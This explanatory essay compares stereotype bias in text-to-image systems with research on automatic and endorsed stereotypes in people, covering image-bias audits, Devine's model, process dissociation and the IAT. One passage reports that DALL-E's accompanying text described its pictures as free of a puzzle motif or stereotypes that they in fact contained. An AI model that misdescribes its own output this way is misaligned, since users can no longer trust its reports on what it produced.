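# Can the gap between automatic and endorsed stereotypes in people explain image models that draw stereotypes and deny them?

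## Image systems that draw stereotypes and reject them in words

A stereotype is a belief or learned association that links a social group with a trait, role or appearance, as in "engineers are men". Psychologists have long found that people who sincerely reject a stereotype can still show its influence on tasks where they aren't asked for their opinion. Text-to-image systems, which turn written requests into pictures, show an outwardly similar pattern. Many draw mostly men when a user asks for "an engineer", while chatbots that use related technology produce text that rejects the same stereotype. Whether the human case explains the machine one is an open question, and loose descriptions of what the machines do cause much of the confusion about it.

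The May 2024 blog post *I asked ChatGPT to make 10 pictures of project managers*, from Rebel's Guide to PM, contains a typical exchange. The blogger, herself a project manager, asked ChatGPT for three pictures of project managers at work, three of project managers with their teams, two of project managers in home offices, and two of project managers in a busy office. Each prompt was neutral, with no mention of sex, race or age. The project manager was a man in all ten pictures, and the women in some of the team pictures had other roles. When she asked why, ChatGPT replied in part, "I apologize for that oversight," and offered two new pictures with women as the managers, which it then produced.

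A model's output is skewed if many pictures from the same neutral prompt show groups in uneven shares, and ten men in ten pictures suggests a skew. The reply to the complaint, though, is a concession rather than a denial.

*Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum in DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, SDXL, and Midjourney* (Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues, 2024) reports something closer to a denial. Wodziński and colleagues gave 53 prompts to four image generators and rated the 249 resulting pictures for ten stereotypes that autistic people contest. One is the puzzle piece, a common emblem of autism that can suggest an incomplete person. The last prompt asked the generators to visualize autism "without using a puzzle theme". They drew puzzles anyway, and the text accompanying DALL-E's picture described it as one that "moves beyond the traditional puzzle piece motif". Wodziński and colleagues think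 the mismatch mirrors human cognition, in which unreflective background knowledge can differ from considered opinion.

The image may contain a puzzle simply because image generators tend to handle negation badly. A prompt that includes the word "puzzle" can produce one regardless of the surrounding words. This does not explain the caption, which we can't explain without knowing what wrote it.

### Where the pictures and the words come from

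Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both included in the autism study, return only pictures. Stand-alone generators like these can produce images skewed toward a stereotype, but they cannot reject the stereotype in words.

In the spring of 2024, ChatGPT combined a chatbot, which held the conversation, with DALL-E 3, a separate image generator for which the chatbot wrote the prompts. The image files from the project-manager exchange show traces of this arrangement. They carry the label DALL·E, and their names begin "A professional project manager working at a desk", which is apparently the chatbot's wording, since the blogger's request was looser. The apology for the ten men therefore came from the chatbot, whose only part in the drawing was to write the prompts. The chatbot most likely wrote the caption about the puzzle motif too, and it could have done so from the request alone, without seeing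 the finished picture.

In a unified multimodal model, the same network helps both to answer questions in words and to generate images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six such models, including Janus, Janus-Pro and VILA-U, in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*. If any image models are comparable to a person who thinks one thing and pictures another, these should be, because of that shared network.

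Most stand-alone generators work by diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a network learns to remove it, guided by the captions. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the request at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end. The unified models in Liu and colleagues' study work more like language models. They predict a picture piece by piece from the request and the pieces so far, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. Both kinds of generator have to fill in details that the request left open. For example, a request for a picture of an engineer may not mention the engineer's sex, but a photorealistic face will usually suggest one. The generator fills in whatever its training made likely, which produces a skew over many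 pictures.

Written answers are trained differently from pictures. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including stereotyped text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. Developers typically train it on example answers and then on comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization, a common method for the second step, each training item pairs a preferred answer with a less preferred answer to the same request, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. If developers prefer answers that reject stereotypes about women and engineering, or that decline to guess a stranger's sex, the model comes to give such answers. This training need not change the pictures. A separate image generator has its own parameters, which training on the chatbot's answers doesn't change. Even in a unified model, a preference between two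 pieces of text doesn't directly specify what to draw.

### What counts as a denial

People often say that these models "deny" their stereotypes. The word covers at least four responses, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A system may reject a stereotype as a claim about the world. For example, when asked whether men make better engineers, it answers that they do not. The evidence for this response comes from tests of text models that involved no pictures. This response is also the most compatible with skewed pictures, because someone can believe that women are as good at engineering as men and still correctly expect the next engineer they meet to be a man.

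Liu and colleagues asked each unified model for the gender of an occupation, offering "male", "female" and "unknown" as options and a blank image as the only visual input. They sampled 100 answers per question. Most of the models gave stereotyped answers, but Janus often declined to pick a sex. Liu and colleagues also had the models draw 160 pictures for each of 50 occupations. In Janus's pictures, the gap between the shares of men and women was 0.87, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means one sex only, so about 93 or 94 of every 100 pictures showed the same sex. Stable Diffusion, which cannot abstain, scored 0.67.

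This is a real dissociation, meaning that a system shows different things on two kinds of test. It is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model rejects the stereotype, because "unknown" is the right answer for a blank image, and a model can give that answer without any view about who ought to be an engineer. Most of the models in the study showed stereotypes in both words and pictures, so for them there is no gap to explain.

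The DALL-E caption is a denial about a particular picture, so anyone can check it by looking, and in this case the puzzle was there. Stereotypes about sex and race are harder to check this way. A single picture of a male engineer is not wrong, and a caption calling it free of stereotypes would be difficult to fault, because the objectionable pattern appears only across the whole set. Wodziński and colleagues also report a mismatch that can be checked in a single picture. DALL-E's text sometimes announced an alternative scene to avoid perpetuating stereotypes, but some of the stereotypes still appeared in the scene.

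An image system that denied a general tendency in itself ("I do not reproduce stereotypes") would be the closest match to a person who sincerely disclaims a prejudice. This is also the kind of denial for which there is the least evidence from image systems. According to the abstract of the autism study, DALL-E explicitly denied perpetuating stereotypes, but the words quoted as support are about a single picture that supposedly had no puzzle in it. To show that a system denies a general tendency it actually has, someone would have to ask it about its own habits, record the answer, and count the stereotypes in a large sample of its pictures.

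### How uneven the pictures are

The evidence for the skew itself is much stronger. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) showed in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that an earlier generation of systems produced pictures that exaggerated existing differences by sex and race, even when prompts described only a job or trait and named no group.

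Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, audited two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestrio ran each prompt 400 times on each system at default settings and kept all 3,200 pictures. DeepFace, a face-analysis library, assigned each face a race, an age and one of two sexes. To measure skin tone, another program masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. After correcting for coloured light, the software took the dominant colour of the remaining skin and matched it to the nearest shade on each of three standard scales.

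The share of men depended heavily on the system and, for GPT Image 1.5, on the exact word:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% men | 13.5% men |
| a person | 63.7% men | 1.0% men |
| an individual | 92.0% men | 10.2% men |
| someone | 27.5% men | 0.5% men |
| all four prompts | 70.6% men | 6.3% men |

DeepFace labelled 96.9% of GPT's faces and 95.9% of Gemini's as white, and it classed no face from Gemini's 1,600 attempts as Black or Asian. The two systems differed slightly more in skin tone. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest), about nine in ten of GPT's faces were type I or II, and fewer than one in a hundred were type IV or darker. Gemini's faces were more varied. For "a person", over half were type III and 17.5% were type IV. Balestrio warns that some of this may be due to make-up, because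 Gemini drew mostly women and the women's faces from both systems often had blush on the cheeks.

These figures show that a neutral prompt does not produce a balanced set of people. They do not show that either system draws stereotypes about occupations, because no prompt named an occupation. Gemini's lean towards women counts against the view that "man" is the default human in such systems. Balestrio suggests that Google may have over-corrected an older bias towards men, which is plausible but remains a guess without an examination of the system itself.

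In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) audited two newer models, GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4, and did include occupations. They based 25 prompts on lecture topics from university courses and made ten pictures per prompt with each model. One prompt asked for a software engineer debugging a project. Two annotators agreed on the labels. GPT Image 2 drew a man in 125 of its 134 pictures of a single person, and all nine women came from prompts about user interfaces. In its pictures of groups, however, 240 of the 460 people were men.

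The same system therefore drew software engineering as 93% male in pictures of one person and 52% male in pictures of groups. Entezami and colleagues cite a survey in which men were about 74% of US bachelor's students in computer science, so the solo pictures overstate the real imbalance and the group pictures understate it. A single fixed association between software and men would not by itself produce both results. Imagen 4 drew men in 87 of 114 single-person pictures, but for prompts about the use of AI, all ten of its pictures showed women, while all ten of GPT Image 2's showed men.

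Differences of this size between systems are normal. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93.0% of pictures for jobs with a male stereotype and 22.5% for jobs with a female one, but the overall share of men ranged from 46.7% to 73.3% across models. In a small comparison of five jobs, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men a little over two thirds of the time, against 84.5% for open models. The comparison used only 20 pictures per job from GPT-image-1, so the margin of error for some of those jobs was about 20 percentage points either way. Press reports often use even smaller samples. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) reports seven men and nine white people from eleven job prompts with one picture each, which illustrates the pattern but is too small a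 sample to measure it.

The size of a skew also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues measured distance from an even split, while Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared pictures with census data. They found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other models they tested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo strayed furthest from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. Which of these two models ranks as more biased therefore depends on which result is used.

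The autism stereotypes have also persisted. Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues reran their 53 prompts on newer versions in a December 2025 follow-up, *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum in Janus-Pro-7B...*, and found no significant difference from the older versions. They also added 53 control prompts about people who are not autistic. The controls scored far lower for the ten stereotypes, which ties the effect to the word "autism" rather than to a general tendency to draw white boys.

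### Two meanings of "implicit" and "explicit"

These audits use "implicit" and "explicit" differently from the psychology of prejudice. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 47,040 prompts and ran eight open generators on it, most of them versions or relatives of Stable Diffusion. They call it "implicit generative bias" when a generator draws only women for the prompt "a nurse", and "explicit generative bias" when it fails to draw a male nurse for the prompt "a male nurse". Both terms describe pictures, and they differ in whether the prompt named a group.

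Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, likewise call a prompt explicit when it names the attribute. They wrote neutral, stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions of 1,831 scenes. The generator Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures from the neutral versions and its opposite in 5%. In the scenes where this default to the stereotype was strongest, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, and explicit requests for its opposite succeeded only 54% of the time. These results are evidence of how hard a default is to override, but they don't measure what any system would answer if asked its opinion.

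Psychologists also use "explicit" and "implicit" to describe kinds of measure or kinds of mental process. Researchers using an explicit measure ask people what they think, while those using an implicit one infer an association from how people perform on another task, such as sorting words quickly. Luo and colleagues credit their usage to the psychologist Bertram Gawronski, who writes about implicit bias in people. They also cite Patricia Devine's 1989 paper on the automatic and controlled components of prejudice, but for a different distinction, between generators that draw the majority group whatever the prompt and generators that pair favoured groups with flattering words.

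In *BiasIG*, a generator with a lot of "implicit" and little "explicit" bias draws men when the prompt leaves sex open and draws women when the prompt asks for women. Readers who know the terms from psychology could mistake this for a person whose automatic associations are more biased than their stated beliefs. Nobody has asked the generator for a belief, and the stand-alone generators in that benchmark have no way to state one. In the studies of image systems, the closest equivalent to a psychologist's explicit measure is the question that Liu and colleagues put to Janus in words. The terms "direct measure", for asking for the opinion itself, and "indirect measure", for inferring an association from performance on another task, are less likely to cause confusion between the two fields.

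## Activated and endorsed stereotypes in people

A person can know a stereotype without believing it. Most people could describe the stereotype of a nurse or an engineer, even if they think it is nonsense. In her 1989 paper *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Patricia Devine built a theory of prejudice on this difference.

Many psychologists at the time thought that prejudice was close to inevitable. They argued that everyone grows up with the stereotypes of their society and automatically applies them to people. Devine accepted that nearly everyone learns the stereotypes, but she objected that this argument confuses knowing a stereotype with reflective endorsement, which means accepting a claim as one's own view after considering it. Feminists, for example, may know the stereotype of women without endorsing it.

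### Old associations and newer beliefs

In Devine's account, children learn stereotypes before they can question them, and the beliefs they later form about the group are newer and less practised. By adulthood the stereotype is a well-practised set of associations. Meeting a member of the group, or just reading a word for it, brings the stereotype to mind without intention and with little effort, which psychologists call automatic activation. Devine's boldest assumption was that this activation is equally strong and equally inescapable in people high and low in prejudice.

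The two groups differ in their beliefs. Highly prejudiced people hold beliefs that largely overlap with the stereotype, so they have nothing to correct. People low in prejudice have to hold the stereotype back and respond from their own beliefs. This is a controlled process, meaning it is intended and effortful, and it takes time and attention. When either runs short, the stereotype can shape the response of someone who sincerely rejects it.

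Devine took the timing from research on word recognition. James Neely (1977) showed people a word and then had them decide whether a string of letters was also a word. He told them, for instance, to expect the name of a bird after "body". When the letters came 250 milliseconds after "body", people were quicker to recognise related words such as "arm", whatever he had told them to expect. When the gap was 2,000 milliseconds, they were quicker to recognise the names of birds and slower to recognise words they weren't expecting. The old association took effect at once, but the new expectation needed time to override it. Devine expected stereotypes and personal beliefs to follow the same pattern.

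### Three studies of White students

Devine tested the theory on White American psychology students, using the stereotype of Black people. She measured the students' prejudice with the Modern Racism Scale, which is scored from −14 to +14 by how much people agree or disagree with seven statements. "High" and "low" prejudice in her studies are relative to the other students.

Devine first checked whether people higher and lower in prejudice know the same stereotype. Forty students anonymously listed what the cultural stereotype contains, and were told to ignore their own opinions. Devine then split them near the median into 21 with higher prejudice scores and 19 with lower ones. Every student had mentioned aggression or crime, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Two judges who read the lists couldn't tell which group the writers belonged to. But with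 about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. "Athletic" was listed by 75% of the higher-prejudice group and 50% of the lower-prejudice group, and even that 25-point difference wasn't significant. Lepore and Brown (1997) strengthened the evidence in *Category and stereotype activation*, where they also found shared knowledge of the stereotype in another 40 people.

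Devine's central study was about activation. People who know a task concerns race can think about their answers, so she used priming, in which exposure to one thing (the prime) affects the response to what comes next. She gave the scale to 483 students and recruited from the top and bottom thirds. In the main part of the study, 78 students looked at a dot while words flashed away from the centre of their vision. Each word appeared for 80 milliseconds and was immediately replaced by a jumble of letters. The students only had to press a button for left or right. Some students saw 100 words of which 80 related to the stereotype, while for the others 20 of the 100 did. These words included names for the group and associated words such as "jazz", "welfare", "lazy" and "athletic", but nothing directly related to hostility.

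The students then read a paragraph about a man called Donald, in what they thought was an unrelated task. The paragraph did not mention his race. Donald does things that could seem hostile or just firm, such as demanding his money back from a shop clerk right after a purchase. The students rated him on twelve traits from 0 to 10. On the traits related to hostility, the average was 7.52 after many stereotype words and 6.87 after few. On the other traits, the averages were 6.00 and 5.89, so the words had not simply lowered the students' overall opinion of Donald. Devine found no significant difference in the effect between students high and low in prejudice.

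She also checked whether people could have read the words. Twelve other students tried to guess each word as it appeared and got 20 right out of 1,200. Another 32 took a recognition test afterwards and did no better than chance. So the students in the main task probably did not deliberately correct for the words or go along with them.

The evidence that activation is *equally* strong in both groups is weaker. It is a failure to find a difference among 78 people, who were split across eight combinations of prejudice level, number of stereotype words and word list. With one of the two word lists, the effect in the low-prejudice students was slightly reversed.

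Another problem is that Devine's primes mixed names for the group with words that are themselves part of the stereotype, such as "lazy" and "welfare". Those words may activate a negative stereotype that the group's name alone would not. In an experiment with 51 people, Lepore and Brown primed only the category, without participants being aware of it. High-prejudice participants then formed a more negative and less positive impression of a target person than high-prejudice participants who had seen no prime. Low-prejudice participants tended in the opposite direction. When Lepore and Brown added negative or positive stereotype content in a further experiment with 45 people, both high- and low-prejudice participants gave more negative ratings, much as in Devine's study.

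So Devine's result seems to hold when the experimenter supplies part of the stereotype. When the experimenter supplies only the category, through a name or a face, what comes to mind apparently depends on the person. Two people can know the same stereotype but differ in how strongly they link the category to its negative content.

### Did anyone suppress anything?

Devine's last study gave people time and an obvious topic. Sixty-seven students first listed other names for Black Americans, including slang. They then had ten minutes to write down all their thoughts about the group, flattering or not, with elaborate precautions to keep them anonymous. The two groups produced similar shares of insulting names, 53% in the higher-prejudice group and 44% in the lower one, and the difference was not significant. Their thoughts were very different. These are the average numbers per person:

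| Type of thought | Higher prejudice | Lower prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trait, e.g. "lazy" | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| Positive trait, e.g. "musical" | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Negative belief, e.g. that Black people cause problems | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| Positive belief, e.g. that the races are equal | 1.17 | 4.52 |

Hostility or violence came up in the lists of 60% of the higher-prejudice students and 9% of the lower-prejudice ones. Devine concluded that the lower-prejudice students had apparently censored the stereotype as it came to mind and replaced it with their beliefs. One student's thought fits this description: "My father says all Blacks are lazy, I think he is wrong."

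But a list of thoughts shows only what people wrote. The low-prejudice students may have suppressed thoughts about violence or had few to begin with, and the lists would look the same either way. Devine's case for suppression therefore depends on the earlier finding of equal activation, which is the weakest part of her argument.

Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, tested the two explanations against each other with a different method. Among people who knew the stereotype of the target group, prejudice was related to differences in automatic activation, but not to differences in the tendency to inhibit the stereotype. Devine's model locates the difference in inhibition. Among people who had no stereotype of the group, prejudice was related to a tendency to activate negative rather than positive concepts, whether or not the concepts belonged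 to the stereotype. Some prejudice therefore seems to be a general negative reaction that doesn't depend on a stereotype.

These objections don't rule out the whole theory. People low in prejudice may still have unwanted associations and have to correct for them. But the objections cast doubt on the idea that everyone starts from the same automatic response and that only the correction differs.

### Activation and application

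Devine's priming study has another gap, because she measured ratings of Donald, which are judgements, and inferred from them that a stereotype had come to mind. Ziva Kunda and Steven Spencer (2003) distinguished the two. A stereotype is activated when it becomes more accessible in someone's mind, and applied when that person uses it to judge somebody. Either can vary without the other. An interviewer might think of a stereotype when a candidate walks in, and then judge the candidate on their answers instead.

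Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon (1991) showed why the distinction matters for Devine's model. Participants watched a video of either an Asian or a White woman holding up cards with incomplete words. Some could be completed with a word from the stereotype of Asian people, such as "POLI_E", which can become "polite" or "police". Participants with no other task produced more stereotypical words when the woman was Asian, but those who had to keep an eight-digit number in mind did not. The stereotype seems not to have come to their minds, even though they could see her.

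This fits poorly with a theory in which stereotypes are always activated and being busy only stops people from correcting them. In a second experiment, Gilbert and Hixon varied when participants were busy. The people who judged the Asian woman most stereotypically had been free to think when they first saw her and were busy later, while she talked about her life. Mental load can thus keep a stereotype from coming to mind, but it can also make people rely more on one that already has. A prediction that distracted people stereotype more therefore needs to specify when they are distracted.

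People's goals also affect whether they activate a stereotype. In experiments by Lisa Sinclair and Kunda (1999), participants criticized by a Black doctor activated the stereotype of Black people, while those praised by a Black doctor inhibited it. Kunda and Spencer propose that people activate a stereotype when it serves a goal, such as discrediting a critic, and can inhibit it when it interferes with one.

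People can also hold a stereotype back on request, within limits. Irene Blair and Mahzarin Banaji (1996) had participants classify first names as male or female just after seeing a word such as "gentle" or "ballet". People were faster when the name fitted the gender stereotype of the word. Blair and Banaji then had some participants expect pairs that went against the stereotype. This weakened the effect when there were 350 milliseconds between word and name, and reversed it when there were 2,000. The timing looks a lot like Neely's, which supports Devine's idea that control needs time. But the effect weakened slightly even at the shorter interval, which shouldn't happen if the fast response is inescapable.

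The distinction is now also standard in research on stereotypes about jobs. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* describes a stereotype as activated when traits linked to a group become more accessible, and as applied when someone uses those traits in responding to a member, typically under conscious control. It contrasts early research, which suggested that merely perceiving a group member activates the stereotype, with later work in which activation varies with the mental resources available and the strength of the stereotype.

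### Payne's task and the arithmetic of control

Most responses mix automatic and controlled processes. Devine used separate tasks to isolate them, but the tasks also differ in many other ways, which makes comparison hard. Keith Payne (2001) estimated both from a single task.

In his weapon identification task, a Black or White face appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool. Participants try to ignore the face and press one key for "gun" or another for "tool". Without time pressure, participants identified guns faster after Black faces than after White ones. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after Black faces.

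To separate the processes, Payne used process dissociation, a method Larry Jacoby had developed for memory research. It compares congruent trials, where the stereotype and the correct answer agree, with incongruent trials, where they conflict. In trials with Black faces, the stereotype suggests the answer "gun", so the trial is congruent when the object is a gun and incongruent when it is a tool.

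Let C be the probability that control succeeds, meaning that the object itself determines the answer. Let A be the probability that the participant gives the stereotypical answer when control fails. On a congruent trial, a participant can be right either because control succeeded, or because it failed and the stereotype happened to supply the right answer. On an incongruent trial, the stereotypical error occurs only if control fails and the stereotype supplies the answer:

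P(correct, congruent) = C + (1 − C) × A

P(stereotypical error, incongruent) = (1 − C) × A

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one leaves C. Dividing the error rate by 1 − C then gives A.

Suppose someone is right on 90% of congruent trials and makes the stereotypical error on 20% of incongruent ones. Control is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and the automatic estimate is 0.20 / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67. This means the object determines the answer on 70% of trials, and on the remaining 30% the person answers "gun" about two times in three.

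Some people lean towards pressing "gun" whatever the face, so we can't attribute all of an A of 0.67 to race. Nor does it mean that a stereotype drives 67% of the answers. To isolate the effect of race, we compare it with A from the trials with White faces. If the same person answered "gun" for 85% of guns and 15% of tools after White faces, C would again be 0.70 but A would be 0.50, which means no lean either way. The effect of the face is the difference between the two values of A, 0.17. In Payne's data, the race of the face changed the automatic estimate and the half-second deadline lowered control, as we would expect if the equations separate two real processes.

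The accuracy of the estimates depends on three assumptions. The first is that C and A are the same on congruent and incongruent trials. If a Black face made tools harder to see, but not guns, the subtraction would give the wrong value for control. The second, independence, is that A does not depend on whether control is likely to succeed. The third, priority, is that the automatic tendency affects the answer only when control has failed.

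This last assumption strongly affects the estimates. For the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, Lindsay and Jacoby (1994) used equations with the opposite priority. In their version, the automatic response determines the answer whenever it occurs, and control matters only when it doesn't. For the same person, who is right on 90% of congruent and 80% of incongruent trials, these equations give an automatic estimate of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and a control estimate of 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89. The estimate of automatic influence drops from 0.67 to 0.10 even though the person's behaviour is the same. Choosing between the two versions takes outside evidence about how people do the task.

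"Control" also means something narrower here than it did for Devine. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, which uses Payne's equations, explains that control in this task is the ability to tell guns from tools. A committed racist who could tell them apart accurately would score high on it. A low-prejudice person who replaces a stereotype with a belief in equality is doing something different, and the equations don't measure beliefs.

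Even in fast tasks like this one, the effect of race depends on how people categorise a face, since everyone belongs to many groups at once. Jones and Fazio varied this categorisation in *Person Categorization and Automatic Stereotyping Effects on Object Identification*. In one experiment, they showed Black women among either Black men or White women to change how much race stood out. Conditions that encouraged people to categorise by race consistently produced automatic racial stereotyping, while conditions that encouraged some other categorisation could eliminate it.

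### What a fast response reveals

Even a reliable effect in a speeded task may not show that a stereotype has come to mind. In *Comparing person and people perception* (Persson, Golubickis and colleagues, 2021), 76 people saw one to four faces of the same sex, followed by a word. Some participants judged whether jobs such as "engineer" or "nurse" were typically masculine or feminine, and others judged objects such as "hammer" or "perfume". They answered faster when the sex of the faces matched the stereotype of the word. Showing more faces did not significantly strengthen this effect.

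Persson and colleagues then fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. If a face has already activated stereotypical words in memory, people should gather evidence about those words more efficiently. Or the face could shift the starting point towards one answer before the word appears. On a scale where 0.50 is neutral, lower values are closer to "masculine" and higher ones closer to "feminine", the starting point was 0.54 after female faces and 0.46 after male ones. They found no evidence of a difference in how efficiently people processed the words. The faces had apparently biased people towards an answer rather than activated their knowledge about engineers and nurses.

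This is less surprising than it sounds, since a female face suggests the answer "feminine". Persson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis whose results are a bigger problem for Devine's strong claim. The average priming effect was 0.52 standard deviations when participants classified words by stereotype, 0.16 when they only had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, and 0.02 when they only had to read the word aloud. Neither of the two smaller effects was statistically significant. If meeting a group member activated the stereotype strongly and inescapably, the effect should also appear in these simpler tasks.

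### Which parts of the model survive

Devine's group has given up the strictest version of her claim. In *Breaking the prejudice habit*, Forscher and Devine (2014) write that the processes behind unintentional bias are "not perfectly automatic", but add that this hardly matters to the people it affects. Bias can appear within 300 to 600 milliseconds of a cue, and telling people to avoid it does little on fast tasks. The later version of the model is also less definite about how people control bias. They might inhibit it, suppress it or correct for it afterwards.

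The idea that control must be slow and effortful has also weakened. Moskowitz, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1999) proposed that people with long-standing egalitarian goals control stereotypes before becoming conscious of them, and without using up mental resources. On this view, a person's values can affect which stereotypes come to mind. Forscher and Devine report a compatible finding that people who want to avoid prejudice for purely personal reasons show less bias on indirect measures than people who also worry about what others think.

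The distinction between knowing a stereotype and endorsing it has survived, as has the finding that people who reject a stereotype can still respond in line with it. Researchers also still hold that activating a stereotype need not lead to biased behaviour. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* criticises conventional antibias training for often overlooking this and treating activation itself as a biased outcome. Devine's experiments cannot settle whether people who say they reject a stereotype really do, although the anonymity of her thought-listing task makes politeness a less plausible explanation for their answers.

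### How people learn to correct themselves

Devine compared automatic stereotyping to a bad habit that persists after a person decides to stop. The person has to remember the decision and practise a different response until it can compete with the habit. Devine and Margo Monteith later developed this idea into an account of how people learn from their own lapses.

When people notice that they have fallen short of a standard they really hold, such as "I should not treat gay job applicants worse than others", they feel guilty. This guilt affects what they do next. In research that Forscher and Devine review, people who believed they had rejected a qualified candidate because of his sexual orientation took more interest in material about reducing bias. People in such studies also slowed down and paid closer attention to their later responses.

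Monteith, Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues, in *Putting the Brakes on Prejudice* (2002), studied how one prejudiced response could help prevent the next. In two experiments, people who became aware of such a response paused, felt guilty and thought back over what had happened. Features of the situation can then become linked to the response and the bad feeling, forming what Monteith and colleagues call "cues for control". In a further experiment, presenting established cues made people pause again. The pause gives the slower process the time that Devine's original model said it needs. In a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of funded projects, Monteith predicted that, with practice, stopping would become an automatic reaction to the stereotype and low-prejudice attitudes would come to mind more readily.

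According to Forscher and Devine, people who avoid prejudice mainly because others disapprove of it seem to learn a different aim, which is to hide their bias. They follow what they think other people's standards are and relax when nobody is watching. When they violate those standards, they feel threatened or angry rather than guilty. When the pressure lifts, they may respond with more prejudice than if nobody had pressured them.

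Either sort of person must notice the lapse for the process to begin. That is hard when the bias is unintentional, and people who think discrimination is always deliberate may take their good intentions as proof that they are unbiased. In 2012 Devine and colleagues tried to make people aware of their bias. They gave participants an indirect test of racial bias and told them their results. Some participants then watched a 45-minute slideshow about unintentional bias and ways to reduce it, such as imagining counter-stereotypical examples, taking another person's perspective and seeking more contact with members of the group. Forscher and Devine report that the bias of those who watched the slideshow, as measured by the indirect test, fell sharply and stayed lower for up to two months.

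Forscher, Devine and others repeated the experiment in 2017 with 292 people, over three times the original number. This time bias on the indirect test also fell in the control group, so the training could not explain the fall. The trained participants did become more concerned about discrimination and more inclined to notice bias in other people and call it wrong.

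## What direct and indirect tests of stereotypes measure

The indirect test in both of those training experiments was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. People sort words or faces under two different pairings of categories, and researchers compare their speed under each. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, counted 767 articles that used the IAT between 2014 and 2018, and 152 that used the next most popular indirect measure. Much of the current evidence that people's automatic and endorsed stereotypes differ comes from comparing IAT scores with questionnaire answers, so it matters what each test measures.

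### Inside an IAT

Take a version about the stereotype that links men with science and women with the arts. The person taking it sees one item at a time, such as "Paul", "Anna", "physics" or "poetry", and presses a left or right key to put it in its category. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe a standard order of seven blocks with 190 trials in all. For this version it would look like this:

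| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | men | women |
| 2 | 20 | science | arts |
| 3 | 20 | men or science | women or arts |
| 4 | 40 | men or science | women or arts |
| 5 | 30 | women | men |
| 6 | 20 | women or science | men or arts |
| 7 | 40 | women or science | men or arts |

Only blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7, in which names alternate with school subjects, count towards the score. Usually, half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because people tend to do better on whichever pairing they do first. Block 5 is longer than block 1 to help participants unlearn the first arrangement.

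Every trial has a correct answer, since "Anna" always belongs with women, and the researchers measure how long participants take to give it. They don't ask participants what they think about women in science.

### From response times to a score

Suppose someone does only four trials under each pairing, with these times in milliseconds:

- men with science: 470, 590, 810 and 930, an average of 700
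- men with arts: 610, 630, 970 and 990, an average of 800

This person is 100 milliseconds slower when the pairing goes against the stereotype. The raw gap makes a poor score, though, because people who are slow in general also tend to have bigger gaps. The standard score, called D, therefore divides the gap by the standard deviation of the person's own times, taken over both pairings together. Here the average of all eight times is 750. The squared distances from it add up to 280,000, and dividing by seven (one less than the number of trials) gives 40,000. The square root of that is 200, so:

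D = (800 − 700) / 200 = 0.50

Someone with the same gap but more erratic times, with a standard deviation of 400, would get 0.25.

In a real test, researchers do this calculation once for blocks 3 and 6 and once for blocks 4 and 7, then average the results. D can range from −2 to 2, and zero means equal speed. Researchers drop trials longer than ten seconds and people who answer more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, who are mostly just pressing keys. After a mistake, the clock keeps running until the person presses the right key, so errors add to the recorded time.

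A D of 0.50 means this person was faster when men shared a key with science. The score compares whole pairings, so it doesn't show whether the person links men strongly with science, women strongly with the arts, or both. Unfamiliar categories and items that are hard to sort also slow people down, which can look like a weak association. People tend to get more extreme scores on their first IAT than on later ones, which may partly explain why bias fell even in the untrained control group of the 2017 experiment.

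Researchers also disagree about whether a score of zero means no preference. Blanton and colleagues (2015) argued that someone with no racial preference would score about half a standard deviation above zero on the race version, so the usual reading overstates how many people prefer White faces. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues responded with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people. It tested predictions that would fail if zero did not mean no preference, and the results matched them almost exactly.

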